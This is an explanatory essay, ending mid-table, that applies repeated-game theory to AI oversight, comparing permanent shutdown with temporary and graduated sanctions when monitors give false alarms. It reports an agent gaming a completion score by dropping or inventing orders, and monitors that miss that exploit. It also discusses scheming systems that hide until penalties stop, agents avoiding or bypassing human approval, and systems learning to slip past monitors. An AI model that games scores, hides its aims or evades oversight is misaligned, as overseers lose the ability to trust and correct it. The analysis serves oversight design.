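# Graduated sanctions versus permanent shutdown when AI oversight gives false alarms

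## How false alarms make punishment costly

Companies that develop advanced AI increasingly use automated monitors to watch their systems. A monitor checks a record of a system's activity, such as its commands, its written reasoning or the signals inside its network, and raises an alarm when the record looks like misbehaviour. Monitors miss some misbehaviour and sometimes flag a system that did nothing wrong. The companies therefore need a rule for responding to alarms they know are unreliable. They might shut the system down permanently, or they might use graduated sanctions, which are penalties that start mild and grow with the number or seriousness of recorded violations.

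An overseer who responds to every alarm with permanent shutdown will eventually shut down a well-behaved system by mistake, but ignoring alarms does not deter misbehavior. Economists have studied the same problem in cartels, business partnerships and workplaces, where one party sees only a noisy sign of what another has done. The mathematics they developed for it, the theory of repeated games, applies to AI oversight with few changes.

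AI developers already have rules for responding to alarms that may be false. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the flag is a false positive. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response, from probes of a model's internal activity to an automated investigation. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a separate tool that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. However, the 30-minute rule doesn't specify how long a pause should last or call for a stronger response to a second alarm than to a first.

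### The oversight game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which the result for each party depends on what the others do. A repeated game is one that the same parties play again and again, so that each can let its conduct today depend on what happened before. The oversight game has two parties, an overseer and an AI system, and every period runs through the same steps:

1. The overseer deploys the system.
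2. The system either behaves well or cheats. The overseer cannot see which.
3. The monitor sounds an alarm or stays silent.
4. The overseer responds according to a rule that the overseer announced, and committed to, before the first period.

A period of honest deployment is worth 1 to the system, and a period of shutdown or suspension is worth 0. Cheating gives the system an extra gain g but harms the overseer enough that the overseer wants to prevent it. "Gain" means whatever the system's training has led it to pursue, and implies nothing about feelings or desires. The game assumes that the system picks the course that yields more gain.

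| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | False-alarm rate: the probability of an alarm in a period in which the system behaved well | 0.02 |
| q | Detection rate: the probability of an alarm in a period in which the system cheated | 0.40 |
| L | Likelihood ratio, q divided by p: how much likelier an alarm is after cheating than after good behaviour | 20 |
| g | The system's extra gain from cheating for one period | 0.5 |
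| δ | Discount factor: the weight, below 1, that a player puts on the next period relative to this one | 0.99 |

The discount factor, δ, is the weight each period gets relative to the one before it. Later periods count for less, either because the players care less about them or because an unrelated event, such as the arrival of a newer model, may end the deployment first. At δ = 0.99, a period 69 periods away counts half as much as the present one. Honest deployment that never ended would be worth 1 + δ + δ² + ..., which equals 1/(1−δ), or 100. Game theorists usually multiply such totals by (1−δ) to get a per-period average, which is easier to compare. On that scale, uninterrupted honest deployment is worth 1, immediate shutdown is worth 0, and every rule for responding to alarms falls somewhere in between.

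*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) reports error rates not far from the example's. An AI agent had to match orders to delivery records and could see a completion score, which it could raise dishonestly, for instance by dropping unfinished orders from the count. Monitors then judged 60 recorded attempts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 of 14 exploits and flagged 1 of 44 honest attempts, so q was about 0.64 and p about 0.02. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 13 of the 14 exploits but also flagged 24 of the 44 honest attempts. Changing the small model's prompt cut its false alarms to zero, but also cut its catches to 4. These figures are rough because there were only 14 exploits, and both rates would differ in another setting. They do show that an overseer can estimate p and q, and can often lower p only by lowering q as well.

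Other formal models of AI oversight share parts of this structure. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), for example, is a repeated game between a human and an AI agent, with a discount factor and a permanent "off" state. The human can step in only when the agent chooses to ask for oversight, whereas the monitor in the game above watches whether or not the system asks.

### When a threat deters

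A system that cheats for one period gains g. It also raises the probability of an alarm in that period from p to q. Write D for the value that an alarm takes away, meaning the difference between what the system can expect after silence and what it can expect after an alarm. The threat deters cheating when

(1−δ) g ≤ δ (q − p) D.

The left side is the gain from cheating. It is multiplied by (1−δ) because the gain arrives in only one period, while the values are averages over all periods. The right side is the extra expected loss, which is the added probability of an alarm, times the loss an alarm causes, times δ because the penalty starts one period later. Checking a single act of cheating is enough. If no single act benefits the cheater, longer patterns of cheating don't either, a standard result in game theory called the one-shot deviation principle.

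With the example's numbers, the left side is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the right side is 0.99 × 0.38 × D, or about 0.376 D. The system must therefore lose at least 0.0133 from an alarm, measured on the per-period scale. In undiscounted terms this is a modest loss, roughly the value of 1.3 periods of honest deployment.

The condition depends on q − p, the amount by which cheating raises the probability of restriction. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, also models AI monitoring as a repeated game, in which an overseer reads noisy audit signals and either keeps or restricts an agent's access. Liu's inequality compares the gain from cheating with the discounted loss from restriction multiplied by q alone, which leaves out p, the probability that an honest agent is restricted anyway. In Liu's own numerical example, a single signal restricts an honest agent half of the time and restricts one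 of the two kinds of cheating agent less often than that. Cheating in that way lowers the agent's risk of restriction, so no loss from restriction, however large, could deter it.

Something similar can happen with real monitors, because q depends on the kind of cheating. Kezendirane also tested an exploit that no prompt had named, in which the agent adds orders nobody asked for and completes them to raise its completed fraction. Gemini usually described the action correctly but flagged none of 25 scripted cases. For that exploit q was zero, so an overseer relying on that monitor could not have deterred it with any penalty, including permanent shutdown.

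### Perfect and noisy monitoring

Suppose first that the monitor never errs, so p = 0 and q = 1, and that the overseer threatens permanent shutdown at the first alarm, a rule game theorists call grim trigger. The system then loses everything if an alarm is raised, so D = 1, and the deterrence condition is 0.005 ≤ 0.99. The system behaves well and the monitor raises no alarms, so the overseer never carries out the threat and honest deployment keeps its full value of 1. A harsher threat doesn't reduce this value, so the overseer has no reason to prefer a milder one.

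Missed misbehaviour does not change this much. A monitor with q = 0.40 and p = 0 overlooks most cheating, but the condition still holds easily, at 0.005 ≤ 0.396, and the overseer still never punishes anyone. False alarms cause losses because the overseer must then sometimes carry out the threat when no one has cheated. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, made this point about earlier theories of cartels, in which firms could detect cheating with certainty. In those theories, the threat of punishment deterred all cheating, so no one ever saw a punishment. When firms see only a noisy signal, punishments happen from time to time even though no firm cheats. Economists call this punishment on the equilibrium path. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its strategy alone, and the path is what happens when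 everyone follows those strategies.

To see what grim trigger costs in the example, restore the false-alarm rate of 0.02 and let v be the value of a deployment in which the system always behaves well. In the current period the deployment yields 1, with weight (1−δ). At the end of the period the monitor stays silent with probability 1−p, and the parties face the same prospect v again. With probability p it sounds a false alarm, and everything afterwards is worth 0. So

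v = (1−δ) × 1 + δ [(1−p) v + p × 0].

Solving for v gives

v = (1−δ) / (1 − δ(1−p)) = 0.01 / 0.0298 ≈ 0.336.

False alarms destroy about two thirds of the value of a well-behaved system. The wrongful shutdown comes after 1/p = 50 periods on average, and more often than not by period 35. Only about 13 in 100 well-behaved systems survive their first 100 periods. With Kezendirane's small monitor at its more sensitive setting, a well-behaved system would last fewer than two periods on average.

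Patience usually helps cooperation in repeated games, because a player who cares about the future has more to lose. Under grim trigger with false alarms, it also makes the rule more wasteful. The value of honest deployment falls from about 0.85 at δ = 0.9 to below 0.05 at δ = 0.999. The date of the wrongful shutdown does not depend on δ, so the more patient the players are, the larger the share of total value that lies beyond that date. In the MIT lecture slides *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, Wolitzky (2024) proves that when two business partners see only a noisy sign of each other's effort, the value of their partnership under grim trigger falls to zero as δ approaches 1.

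Wolitzky attributes this kind of loss to the form of the punishment. Shutting down a useful system or dissolving a productive partnership destroys value, whereas a fine moves value from one party to another. In one version of Wolitzky's example, each partner has a separate signal, and a partner with a bad signal pays the other. If the partners are patient enough, they lose nothing overall. The oversight game has no such payments, so when a false alarm leads to shutdown, the overseer loses the system's work and nobody gains it.

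Grim trigger is also far harsher than deterrence requires. With v = 0.336 at stake, the extra expected loss from cheating is 0.99 × 0.38 × 0.336, or about 0.126, which is about 25 times the gain of 0.005. If the loss after an alarm were only the 0.0133 needed for deterrence, false alarms would lower the value of honest deployment by g/(L−1), or about 0.026, instead of 0.664. This difference is the main argument for considering other rules, although it depends on the overseer knowing g, p and q reasonably well.

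### Why every alarm is false when the rule works

Suppose the overseer has announced a rule that satisfies the deterrence condition, and the system responds as the game assumes. The system then never cheats, so every alarm is false. When the monitor sounds, the overseer, who understands the game, knows that the system has done nothing wrong. Punishing it would destroy something useful in response to a false alarm.

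But an overseer who ignores the alarm for this reason has adopted a different rule. If the same reasoning applies to every alarm, the system loses nothing when an alarm sounds, so D is zero and the deterrence condition fails. The system then cheats, because it earns 1.5 in each period by cheating and only 1 by behaving well. The alarms become true, since they were false only because the prospect of punishment kept the system from cheating.

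Green and Porter found the same thing in their model of a cartel, where each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output. A low price could result from weak demand or secret overproduction. In equilibrium no firm overproduces, and every firm can work this out, so they know a low price reflects weak demand. They still respond with a period of low profits for everyone, because otherwise overproducing would be profitable.

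An alarm triggers this kind of penalty without any finding of guilt, and the overseer has to impose it while believing the system innocent. For that reason, the game has the overseer commit to the rule in advance, and a real overseer will be tempted to forgive the system when an alarm occurs.

An overseer can still investigate an alarm. An inquiry that finds new evidence, such as a log showing that a flagged command was harmless, lowers p just as a better monitor would, and the overseer can write it into the rule from the start, as OpenAI did with its 30 minutes. The problem arises when an inquiry finds no new evidence and the overseer clears the system anyway, reasoning that a system under such a rule would have had no reason to cheat. The overseer could use the same reasoning to clear every system after every alarm.

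The result is exact only when deterrence is complete. If the system still cheated in one period out of 20, say because it sometimes misjudged its chances, true alarms would occur in 2 per cent of all periods and false alarms in 1.9 per cent. About half of all alarms would then be true, so an alarm would be some evidence of cheating.

### Hidden actions and hidden types

So far the system could behave either way, and the purpose of the rule was to make good behaviour the better choice. Economists call this moral hazard, the problem of getting an agent to behave well when the overseer cannot see its actions. Adverse selection is the problem of telling good agents from bad ones when the overseer cannot see their type. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) separates the two by timing. In adverse selection the agent has private information about its type before the interaction starts,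 and in moral hazard it takes a hidden action during the interaction.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) illustrate moral hazard with an employee who may shirk when the employer isn't watching, and adverse selection with a used car whose faults only the seller knows. They argue that both problems arise with AI agents but need different remedies. Better monitoring and feedback based on results can address moral hazard, while adverse selection calls for stronger screening and evaluation.

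An alarm is evidence of cheating only if the overseer thinks the system might cheat. Suppose that one system in 100 is a bad type that cheats in every period whatever the penalty, and that the other 99 never cheat. Before any alarm, the odds that a system is bad are 1 to 99. An alarm multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, L = 20, which raises the probability to about 17 per cent. A second alarm in the next period raises it to about 80 per cent. Each period without an alarm lowers the odds, multiplying them by 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61. In the pure moral-hazard game, the overseer starts out certain that the system is behaving well, so the odds of cheating start at zero and stay there however many alarms follow.

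Shutdown also removes bad systems that do not respond to threats. The deterrence condition does not apply to these systems. Under grim trigger, such a system lasts 2.5 periods on average and a good one lasts 50. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common bad systems are and how much harm one can do before it is shut down.

Real AI systems may present both problems at once. Rauba and colleagues' main case is scheming, in which a language model covertly pursues its own goals. A scheming system has a hidden type, but it also chooses when to act on it. If it behaves well for as long as the penalties deter it, its record of alarms will look like a good system's. The penalties could then work for a long time without the overseer learning anything about what the system would do if they stopped.

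### Four answers to an alarm

Permanent shutdown means the overseer ends the deployment at the first alarm, accepting that this will shut down some well-behaved systems. Temporary restriction means the overseer suspends the system or reduces its permissions for a fixed time, then resumes normal deployment. All-or-nothing punishment, which economists call bang-bang punishment, allows only the best or the worst available future after each signal. The overseer can apply it rarely, so that most alarms change nothing and a few end the deployment. Graduated sanctions start with a mild penalty for a first recorded violation and become heavier as violations accumulate or grow more serious.

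## The case for permanent shutdown

Shutdown at the first alarm destroys about two thirds of a well-behaved system's value in the running example. Anyone who defends permanent shutdown has to show either that permanence achieves something a milder penalty cannot or that the overseer can keep the permanence and avoid most of the waste, and there are arguments for both.

### The harshest threat deters the most

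The oldest argument comes from games in which every player sees exactly what the others do. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, trace it at least to a 1971 paper by the economist James Friedman. All the players follow a rule called grim trigger. They cooperate until one of them departs from the agreed course, then switch permanently to a course that leaves that player worse off. Players who care enough about the future therefore have no reason to depart.

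How much they must care depends on what a player gets from cooperating, from departing for one period, and from the punishment. The discount factor δ must be at least

(departing − cooperating) / (departing − punishment).

In the oversight game, the system gets 1 per period for cooperating, 1.5 for cheating and 0 while punished. With a perfect monitor, permanent shutdown deters cheating whenever δ is at least 0.5/1.5, or one third. A one-period suspension deters it only when δ is at least one half, because the system gains 0.5 now and loses 1 in the next period. If the gain from cheating were 1.2, a one-period suspension would fail at every δ below 1, while permanent shutdown would work when δ is about 0.55 or higher. Shutdown takes away everything the overseer can offer, so with a perfect monitor it deters any cheating that a milder rule would deter.

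### Severity in place of detection

A second argument concerns monitors that miss most misbehaviour. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. Deterrence then depends on the probability of conviction multiplied by the severity of the punishment. If the state halves the probability and doubles the punishment, risk-neutral people commit as many offences as before, and the state spends less on police and courts. The cheapest policy is therefore to convict very rarely and punish very heavily. Rare, heavy punishments deter risk-averse people even more strongly.

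The conclusion fails for people who enjoy risk, because a change in the probability of conviction affects them more than an equal percentage change in the punishment. Becker thought the crime statistics of the time suggested that offenders enjoy risk.

In the oversight game, deterrence depends on (q − p) × D, so a large loss D can make up for a low detection rate q. Shutdown at the first alarm imposes a loss of 0.336, which deters cheating as long as q is at least 0.035. The threat would still work if the monitor missed 96 per cent of cheating. A penalty of 0.0133, the lightest that works at q = 0.40, would fail if q fell at all below 0.40.

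The overseer could also follow Becker more literally and monitor less often. If the monitor runs in one period out of ten, chosen at random, p and q both fall by a factor of ten, to 0.002 and 0.04. Permanent shutdown still deters cheating, because cheating adds an expected loss of 0.031 for a gain of 0.005. A well-behaved system now lasts 500 periods on average instead of 50, and its value rises from 0.336 to about 0.83. But a bad system that ignores threats runs for 25 periods on average instead of 2.5.

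Becker's measure of social loss includes the harm from offences and the costs of catching and punishing offenders. It has no term for punishing the innocent, which is the main drawback of permanent shutdown. Becker did see one limit on severity, which is that judges and juries may refuse to convict when penalties are very high.

### Reasons not to give a second chance

If the alarm was true, a system given a milder penalty may go on to cause harm that nobody can undo, such as letting a copy of its weights leave the company's control. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model.) An overseer who waits for a third alarm before shutting a system down leaves a bad one running for 7.5 periods on average, compared with 2.5 under shutdown at the first alarm. Whether the five extra periods matter depends on how much harm the system can do in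 each.

A warned system may also learn to hide better. Suppose the system learned from a first penalty which actions set off the monitor, and q fell from 0.40 to 0.10. The loss needed for deterrence would rise almost fivefold, from 0.0133 to 0.063. If q fell to 0.02, the same as the false-alarm rate, no penalty would deter anything.

This argument assumes that the system can retain what it learned from a warning, such as through further training on the flagged episode or notes that later sessions can read. A system with fixed weights and no memory begins each session as it did before the warning. The worry therefore applies mainly when overseers retrain a flagged system and put it back to work. Shutdown does not remove the worry entirely, because the developer may train a successor on records of what the monitor caught.

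The last of these arguments is that a simple rule is hard to get around by persuasion. Under a graduated scheme, someone has to decide how serious a violation was, whether it repeats an earlier one, and how good the system's explanation is. Each decision gives a system that writes persuasively, or staff who need its work done, a chance to argue for leniency. If every alarm means shutdown, the only question is whether an alarm sounded. But an overseer who allows no argument also gives up inquiries like OpenAI's 30-minute check, and so accepts a higher false-alarm rate.

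### Models with a permanent "off" state

Formal models suggest that permanent shutdown gives an AI system a reason to avoid oversight that depends on its cooperation. Overman and Bayati analyse a strict-shutdown version of their game, in which a human who oversees a request can only switch the agent off. The agent then enters an "absorbing" state, meaning one that nobody can leave, which is worth 0 to both sides.

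An agent expects a payoff of V from carrying out its proposed action and continuing afterwards, and the human oversees with probability r. If the agent acts alone, it gets V. If it asks, it gets V when the human trusts it and 0 when the human oversees, which averages (1 − r)V. Asking therefore lowers its expected payoff by rV. If the human oversees one request in five, each request lowers the expected payoff by a fifth and brings the agent nothing in return. As long as V is positive, the agent does better never to ask.

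Overman and Bayati derive this loss while proving a lemma about the human's side. The lemma supports their main theorem, that a move towards autonomy cannot harm the human if it benefits the agent. For strict shutdown, they assume that the human values the proposed action and its consequences at least as highly as the agent does. This assumption rules out actions that are good for the agent and bad for the human, which is the case where an overseer most wants an off switch. The agent's loss from asking does not depend on this assumption.

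Experiments suggest that language models can learn to ask for oversight when asking usually leads to a correction. Two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model, one acting as the agent and one as the human, were trained on tool-use tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. When the agent asked and the human model chose to oversee, the agent either continued safely or stopped that task. Both models received the same reward. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of the risky decision points and 3.9 per cent of the safe ones. The experiments used shared rewards instead of the strict-shutdown rule, so they do not show how much permanent shutdown would have discouraged the agent from asking.

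A defender of permanent shutdown can answer that only the monitor's alarms should trigger it, and that a system that reports a problem or asks for review should be exempt. This would remove the penalty for asking in Overman and Bayati's model, provided the system could rely on the exemption.

Even a system that shares the human's goals completely may have reason to avoid the off switch. In an earlier model, the off-switch game of 2017, an AI assistant that is unsure what the human wants does best to let a rational, fully informed human decide. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the assistant knows. In their main example a human wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has code that is either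 "legacy" or "modern", and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and both sides receive the same payoff if the code runs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the human switches the assistant off, the payoff is 0. When the assistant always waits for approval, the human switches it off on version 1.0, where they expect an average payoff of −1 from running the code, and lets the code run on version 2.0, where they expect +2. The overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the human makes the same choices as before, but the payoffs in the four cases are +3, −1, 0 and +5, which average 7/4. In this game, no plan in which the assistant always waits for approval achieves as high an average.

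Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss when the human knows everything the assistant knows. They also construct a case in which giving the human more information leads the assistant to defer less. Similarly, an assistant that can report everything it has observed can always defer, but one that can send only a few messages may defer less than if it could send none.

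The game lasts for a single round, so switching the assistant off loses only one action. Permanent shutdown would also lose future work. If that loss reduced each side's payoff by 0.5, the advantage of acting alone on legacy code would grow from 0.75 to 0.875. If it exceeded 1, a human whose assistant always waited would stop using the switch, because letting unsuitable code run would do less harm on average than losing the assistant.

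These results come from a model in which the human and the AI system have identical goals, the human is perfectly rational, and human feedback is free. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The results still count against any plan that depends on the system submitting to shutdown, so an overseer who threatens permanent shutdown needs a monitor and a switch that work without the system's help.

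### Shutting down only after enough evidence

Capitaine and colleagues offer the best modern defence of permanent punishment, because their rule does not impose it in response to a single bad signal. In their game, the players agree to choose among actions with certain probabilities, but each sees only the resulting actions. One unusual action does not prove that a player has changed the probabilities, just as one alarm does not prove cheating. The players therefore test the hypothesis that everyone is complying after every period, and punish forever once the evidence against it is strong enough.

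The test keeps a running measure of the evidence against each player:

1. The measure starts at 1.
2. Before each period, the observers estimate from past actions how often the player uses each action. They add one to every count so that no estimate is zero.
3. After the period, they multiply the measure by the estimated probability of the action they saw, divided by its agreed probability.
4. If the measure reaches a threshold set in advance, they switch to permanent punishment.

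When a player complies, the estimates settle close to the agreed probabilities and the measure has no tendency to grow, but if the player consistently departs from those probabilities, the measure grows until it crosses the threshold. Ville's inequality (1939) guarantees that, for a player who complies, the probability that the measure *ever* reaches 1/γ is at most γ, an error rate the players choose. This limit covers the whole infinite game, however often the observers look and whenever they decide to stop. By contrast, an observer who repeats an ordinary significance test after every period will eventually reject a true hypothesis.

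A simpler version works in the oversight game because the overseer knows p and q. Each alarm multiplies the measure by L, or 20, and each quiet period multiplies it by about 0.61. With γ = 0.01 the threshold is 100, so one alarm is not enough to cross it, but two in the first four periods are. At most one well-behaved system in 100 is ever shut down, so honest deployment keeps at least 0.99 of its value, compared with 0.336 under shutdown at the first alarm. A system that cheats in every period lasts about 6.5 periods on average and collects a total value of about 0.1, far less than it would get by behaving well.

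#### The two errors and the equilibrium

A test for cheating can make a Type I error, which shuts down a system that complied, or a Type II error, which leaves a cheating system in place. Capitaine and colleagues prove that permanent punishment sustains cooperation if the test controls both. The probability of ever punishing compliant players must be at most γ, and the expected time to catch any departure larger than some size ε must be finite. Smaller departures may go undetected, but they bring a gain of at most ε.

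Under these conditions, each player receives at least a share 1 − γ of the value of full cooperation, and no player can gain more than ε + γ by deviating. The players must also be patient enough to care about a delayed punishment. This strategy therefore needs a sufficiently high δ^τ, where τ is the longest expected time to detection, rather than just a sufficiently high δ as in Friedman's strategy. In the example, δ^τ must be at least 0.34. It is about 0.94 when detection takes 6.5 periods, and the condition would hold even if detection took 100.

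#### What slower punishment costs

An undeterred system can do more harm in the extra time. A bad system that cheats in every period runs for 6.5 periods instead of 2.5, and a stricter limit on wrongful shutdowns lets it run longer. Smaller departures also take longer to detect. In Capitaine and colleagues' upper bound on the expected detection time, one term grows with 1/ε² and another with 1/ε⁵, where ε is the size of the departure, so halving ε multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 32.

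The guarantee also covers only steady departures. The simplified test is even weaker because it is designed to detect a system that cheats all the time. A system that cheated in three periods out of ten would lower the measure on average. The full test would catch that system because it estimates the alarm rate from the record. Both tests have trouble catching a system that behaves well first and cheats later. In the simplified test, 50 honest periods with one false alarm lower the measure so much that the system would then have to cheat constantly for about 30 periods before the measure reached the threshold.

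For this reason Capitaine and colleagues propose a second rule, which divides the game into blocks and judges each one separately. A good record no longer protects a player in later blocks, and the result covers every kind of departure, including ones that adapt to the test. Suppose the overseer counts alarms over 20 periods and shuts the system down permanently if there are three or more. A system that cheats throughout has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving its first block. A well-behaved one has about a 0.7 per cent chance of failing any given block, lasts about 2,800 periods on average and keeps 97 per cent of its value.

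Under the block rule, however, wrongful punishment is certain to happen eventually. Capitaine and colleagues prove this for their own test and note that it may be unacceptable where fairness matters. The block rule also leaves some room for cheating late in a block, because a system that knew it had caused no alarms in the first 18 periods could cheat in the last two without risking shutdown.

Both rules greatly weaken the objection that false alarms make permanent punishment wasteful. They also weaken the argument from irreversible harm, because the system keeps running after the first alarm. An overseer who fears that the next violation could be catastrophic cannot wait for a second alarm.

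### When a small offence costs as much as a large one

An overseer who shuts a system down for a minor violation has nothing worse to threaten for a major one. This removes what economists call marginal deterrence, the added penalty for a worse offence that gives an offender a reason to stop at the lesser one. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published in 1970) raised the problem for criminal law. *Marginal deterrence in enforcement of law* (Mookherjee and Png 1994) later analysed it formally for people who can choose how serious an offence to commit.

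In the oversight game, suppose the system will commit either a small offence with gain g and detection rate q, or a large one with gain G and detection rate Q. It prefers the small offence only if

(1−δ)(G − g) ≤ δ(Q − q)D.

The loss D is the same for both offences, since an alarm for either one ends the deployment. If the monitor detects both equally often, the right side is zero and the system chooses the offence with the larger gain.

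The simplest reply is that a system deterred from both offences never faces this choice. Under shutdown at the first alarm, the system in the example forgoes any gain worth less than about 12.6 periods of honest deployment, so it forgoes both a small offence worth 0.5 and a large one worth 5. The objection applies only if some offence is tempting enough to commit despite the threat, or if the system misjudges its chances.

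Once a system expects to be shut down, it has nothing left to lose between the alarm and the shutdown, whether the alarm was true or false. The overseer can shorten that interval by cutting off the system's output at once and deciding later whether to make the shutdown permanent. OpenAI's tool for halting a model within 35 seconds would help here, though a fast system can do a lot in that time.

Another reply is that serious offences may be easier to detect. If Q is well above q, the same penalty deters the large offence more strongly, and the overseer can widen this difference by concentrating monitoring on the most dangerous actions. Whether Q is higher depends on the monitor, since a harmful act may leave fewer traces than a trivial one. Becker's analysis only partly supports this reply. He recommends a higher probability of conviction for more damaging offences, but also heavier punishment,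 which is impossible under a rule that starts with the maximum.

The overseer could also reserve permanent shutdown for serious violations and use milder sanctions for the rest. That would restore marginal deterrence, but the rule would then be a form of graduated sanctions.

### What "permanent" means when a copy survives

In the formal models, a system that is shut down stays off. A developer can restart a real AI model if it has kept the model's weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. As worded, this would cover a released model that the company withdrew after an alarm.

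Keeping the weights does not by itself weaken the threat of permanent shutdown. A stored model that never runs again earns 0 in every period, just as a deleted one does, unless its training has led it to value the survival of its weights. The overseer can study the stored copy for signs of misbehaviour and restore it if new evidence clears it. Deletion would destroy the evidence in the weights and make every wrongful shutdown final. It would also prevent anyone from later stealing the file or putting it back into service, which may matter more if the model is very dangerous.

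The overseer also has to decide what to shut down, because developers often run many copies of a model at once. If 100 well-behaved copies each have a false-alarm rate of 0.02, the probability of at least one false alarm in the first period is about 87 per cent. Withdrawing the whole model at the first alarm would therefore end most deployments of this size in the first period. Switching off only the flagged copy is much less disruptive, but it may deter little if the other copies can keep pursuing the same goal.

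Capitaine and colleagues' test offers a partial solution because they raise its threshold in proportion to the number of players being watched. For 100 copies, the threshold would be 10,000 instead of 100. The probability of ever withdrawing a well-behaved model would stay below 1 per cent, and the test would take about 12 periods to catch a copy that cheated in every one.

The possibility of restoration weakens the threat of permanent shutdown if the system expects the overseer to restore it, because the shutdown then amounts to a long suspension. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, a shutdown that ends after 100 periods takes away only about 63 per cent of what a permanent one would.

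## The case for temporary restriction

A temporary restriction ends at a time fixed in advance, unlike a shutdown that the overseer may later reverse. In the running example, losing only about 1.3 periods of honest deployment per alarm would deter the system from cheating, so a short restriction may be enough.

### A cartel that punishes and then forgives

In Friedman's version of grim trigger, firms that suspect cheating compete with each other forever. Green and Porter let the punishment end. Their cartel works as follows:

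1. The firms agree to hold back output so that the price stays high, and they agree on a trigger price.
2. Each firm chooses its output, which its rivals cannot see. Total output and a random change in demand together set the market price, which everyone sees.
3. If the price stays at or above the trigger, the firms go on holding back output.
4. If the price falls below the trigger, every firm switches to its competitive output for T periods, whatever happens to prices in the meantime. Then all of them return to the agreement.

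Suppose one firm produces x in each cooperative period while its rivals keep to the agreement. Write π(x) for its expected profit in such a period, c for its profit in a competitive period, and F(x) for the probability that the price falls below the trigger. F(x) rises with x, because extra output pushes the price down. The firm's total expected profit V, discounted to the present, is then

V = c/(1−δ) + (π(x) − c) / (1 − δ + δ(1−δ^T) F(x)).

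The first term is what the firm would earn if the industry competed forever. The second is the value of cooperation, which shrinks if punishments become more frequent or longer.

A firm keeps to the agreement if raising x slightly would not increase V. That gives the first-order condition

π′(x) = F′(x) × δ(1−δ^T) (V − c/(1−δ)).

The left side is the extra profit from a little more output. The right side is the added probability of a punishment phase multiplied by what the phase would cost the firm. The deterrence condition in the oversight game likewise compares a gain with the added expected loss from punishment, except that the system chooses between two actions and a firm can choose any level of output.

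The firms have to punish a low price even though they know it reflects only weak demand, but this is easy for them because no firm gains by ending the price war alone. Competitive output is, by definition, each firm's best response when the others are competing. An overseer, however, has a reason to end a suspension early, since it loses useful work every day the suspension lasts.

In Green and Porter's model, price wars help hold a working cartel together. Economists had usually read a sudden price war as the collapse of a cartel or an attack on a new competitor. Green and Porter describe a hypothetical industry in which a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks, which is close to estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. By the same reasoning, occasional suspensions in an AI system's record do not show that deterrence has failed.

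### How long a suspension must last

In the oversight game, a suspended system earns 0 for T periods and then returns to normal deployment. The value v of a well-behaved system therefore satisfies

v = (1−δ) + δ [(1−p) v + p δ^T v],

which gives

v = (1−δ) / (1 − δ[1 − p(1−δ^T)]).

This is Green and Porter's value equation on the per-period scale, with a cooperative profit of 1, a punishment profit of 0 and a trigger probability of p. An alarm delays all the system's expected payoffs by T periods, so it causes a loss of D = (1−δ^T) v.

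With a one-period suspension, v is 0.981 and D is 0.0098. The expected loss from cheating is 0.99 × 0.38 × 0.0098, or about 0.0037, which is less than the gain of 0.005, so the system cheats. With a two-period suspension, v is 0.962 and D is 0.0191. The expected loss rises to about 0.0072, which is more than the gain, so the system behaves well.

Simple averages, which ignore discounting, give the same answer. A system that always cheats works for 2.5 periods between suspensions and earns 1.5 in each. If suspensions last one period, it averages 3.75/3.5, or about 1.07 per period, while a well-behaved system averages 50/51, or about 0.98. If they last two periods, the cheating system averages about 0.83 and the well-behaved one about 0.96.

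False alarms therefore reduce a well-behaved system's value by about 4 per cent under a two-period suspension, compared with 66 per cent under shutdown at the first alarm. Patience hardly changes the loss under suspension. As δ approaches 1, the value under suspension approaches 1/1.04, or 0.9615, because the system always resumes operation, while the value under shutdown at the first alarm falls to zero.

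Longer suspensions deter larger gains from cheating, at a rising cost to well-behaved systems:

| Length of suspension | Largest gain g deterred | Value of honest deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.37 | 0.981 |
| 2 periods | 0.72 | 0.962 |
| 3 periods | 1.06 | 0.944 |
| 5 periods | 1.68 | 0.912 |
| 10 periods | 3.02 | 0.841 |
| 20 periods | 5.03 | 0.735 |
| Permanent | 12.6 | 0.336 |

The overseer can also use a longer suspension as a safety margin against errors in its estimates. The estimated detection rate is 0.40, and the two-period rule stops working if the true rate is below about 0.28. A five-period suspension works down to about 0.13 and still keeps 91 per cent of the value. An overseer unsure how good the monitor is might reasonably accept that loss.

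### Restricting part of what a system does

Full suspension is often more than the overseer needs. A coding agent might lose its access to the internet, for instance, or have to wait for a person to approve each command, and still do useful work. Suppose that a restricted system earns r per period, somewhere between 0 and 1. Green and Porter's equation already covers this case, because their firms go on earning the competitive profit c during a price war. The value of honest deployment becomes

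v = r + (1−r) v₀,

where v₀ is the value under a full suspension of the same length. The loss from an alarm becomes D = (1−r)(1−δ^T) v₀, so a milder restriction has to last longer.

| Value of a restricted period, r | Shortest restriction that deters | Value of honest deployment |
|---|---|---|
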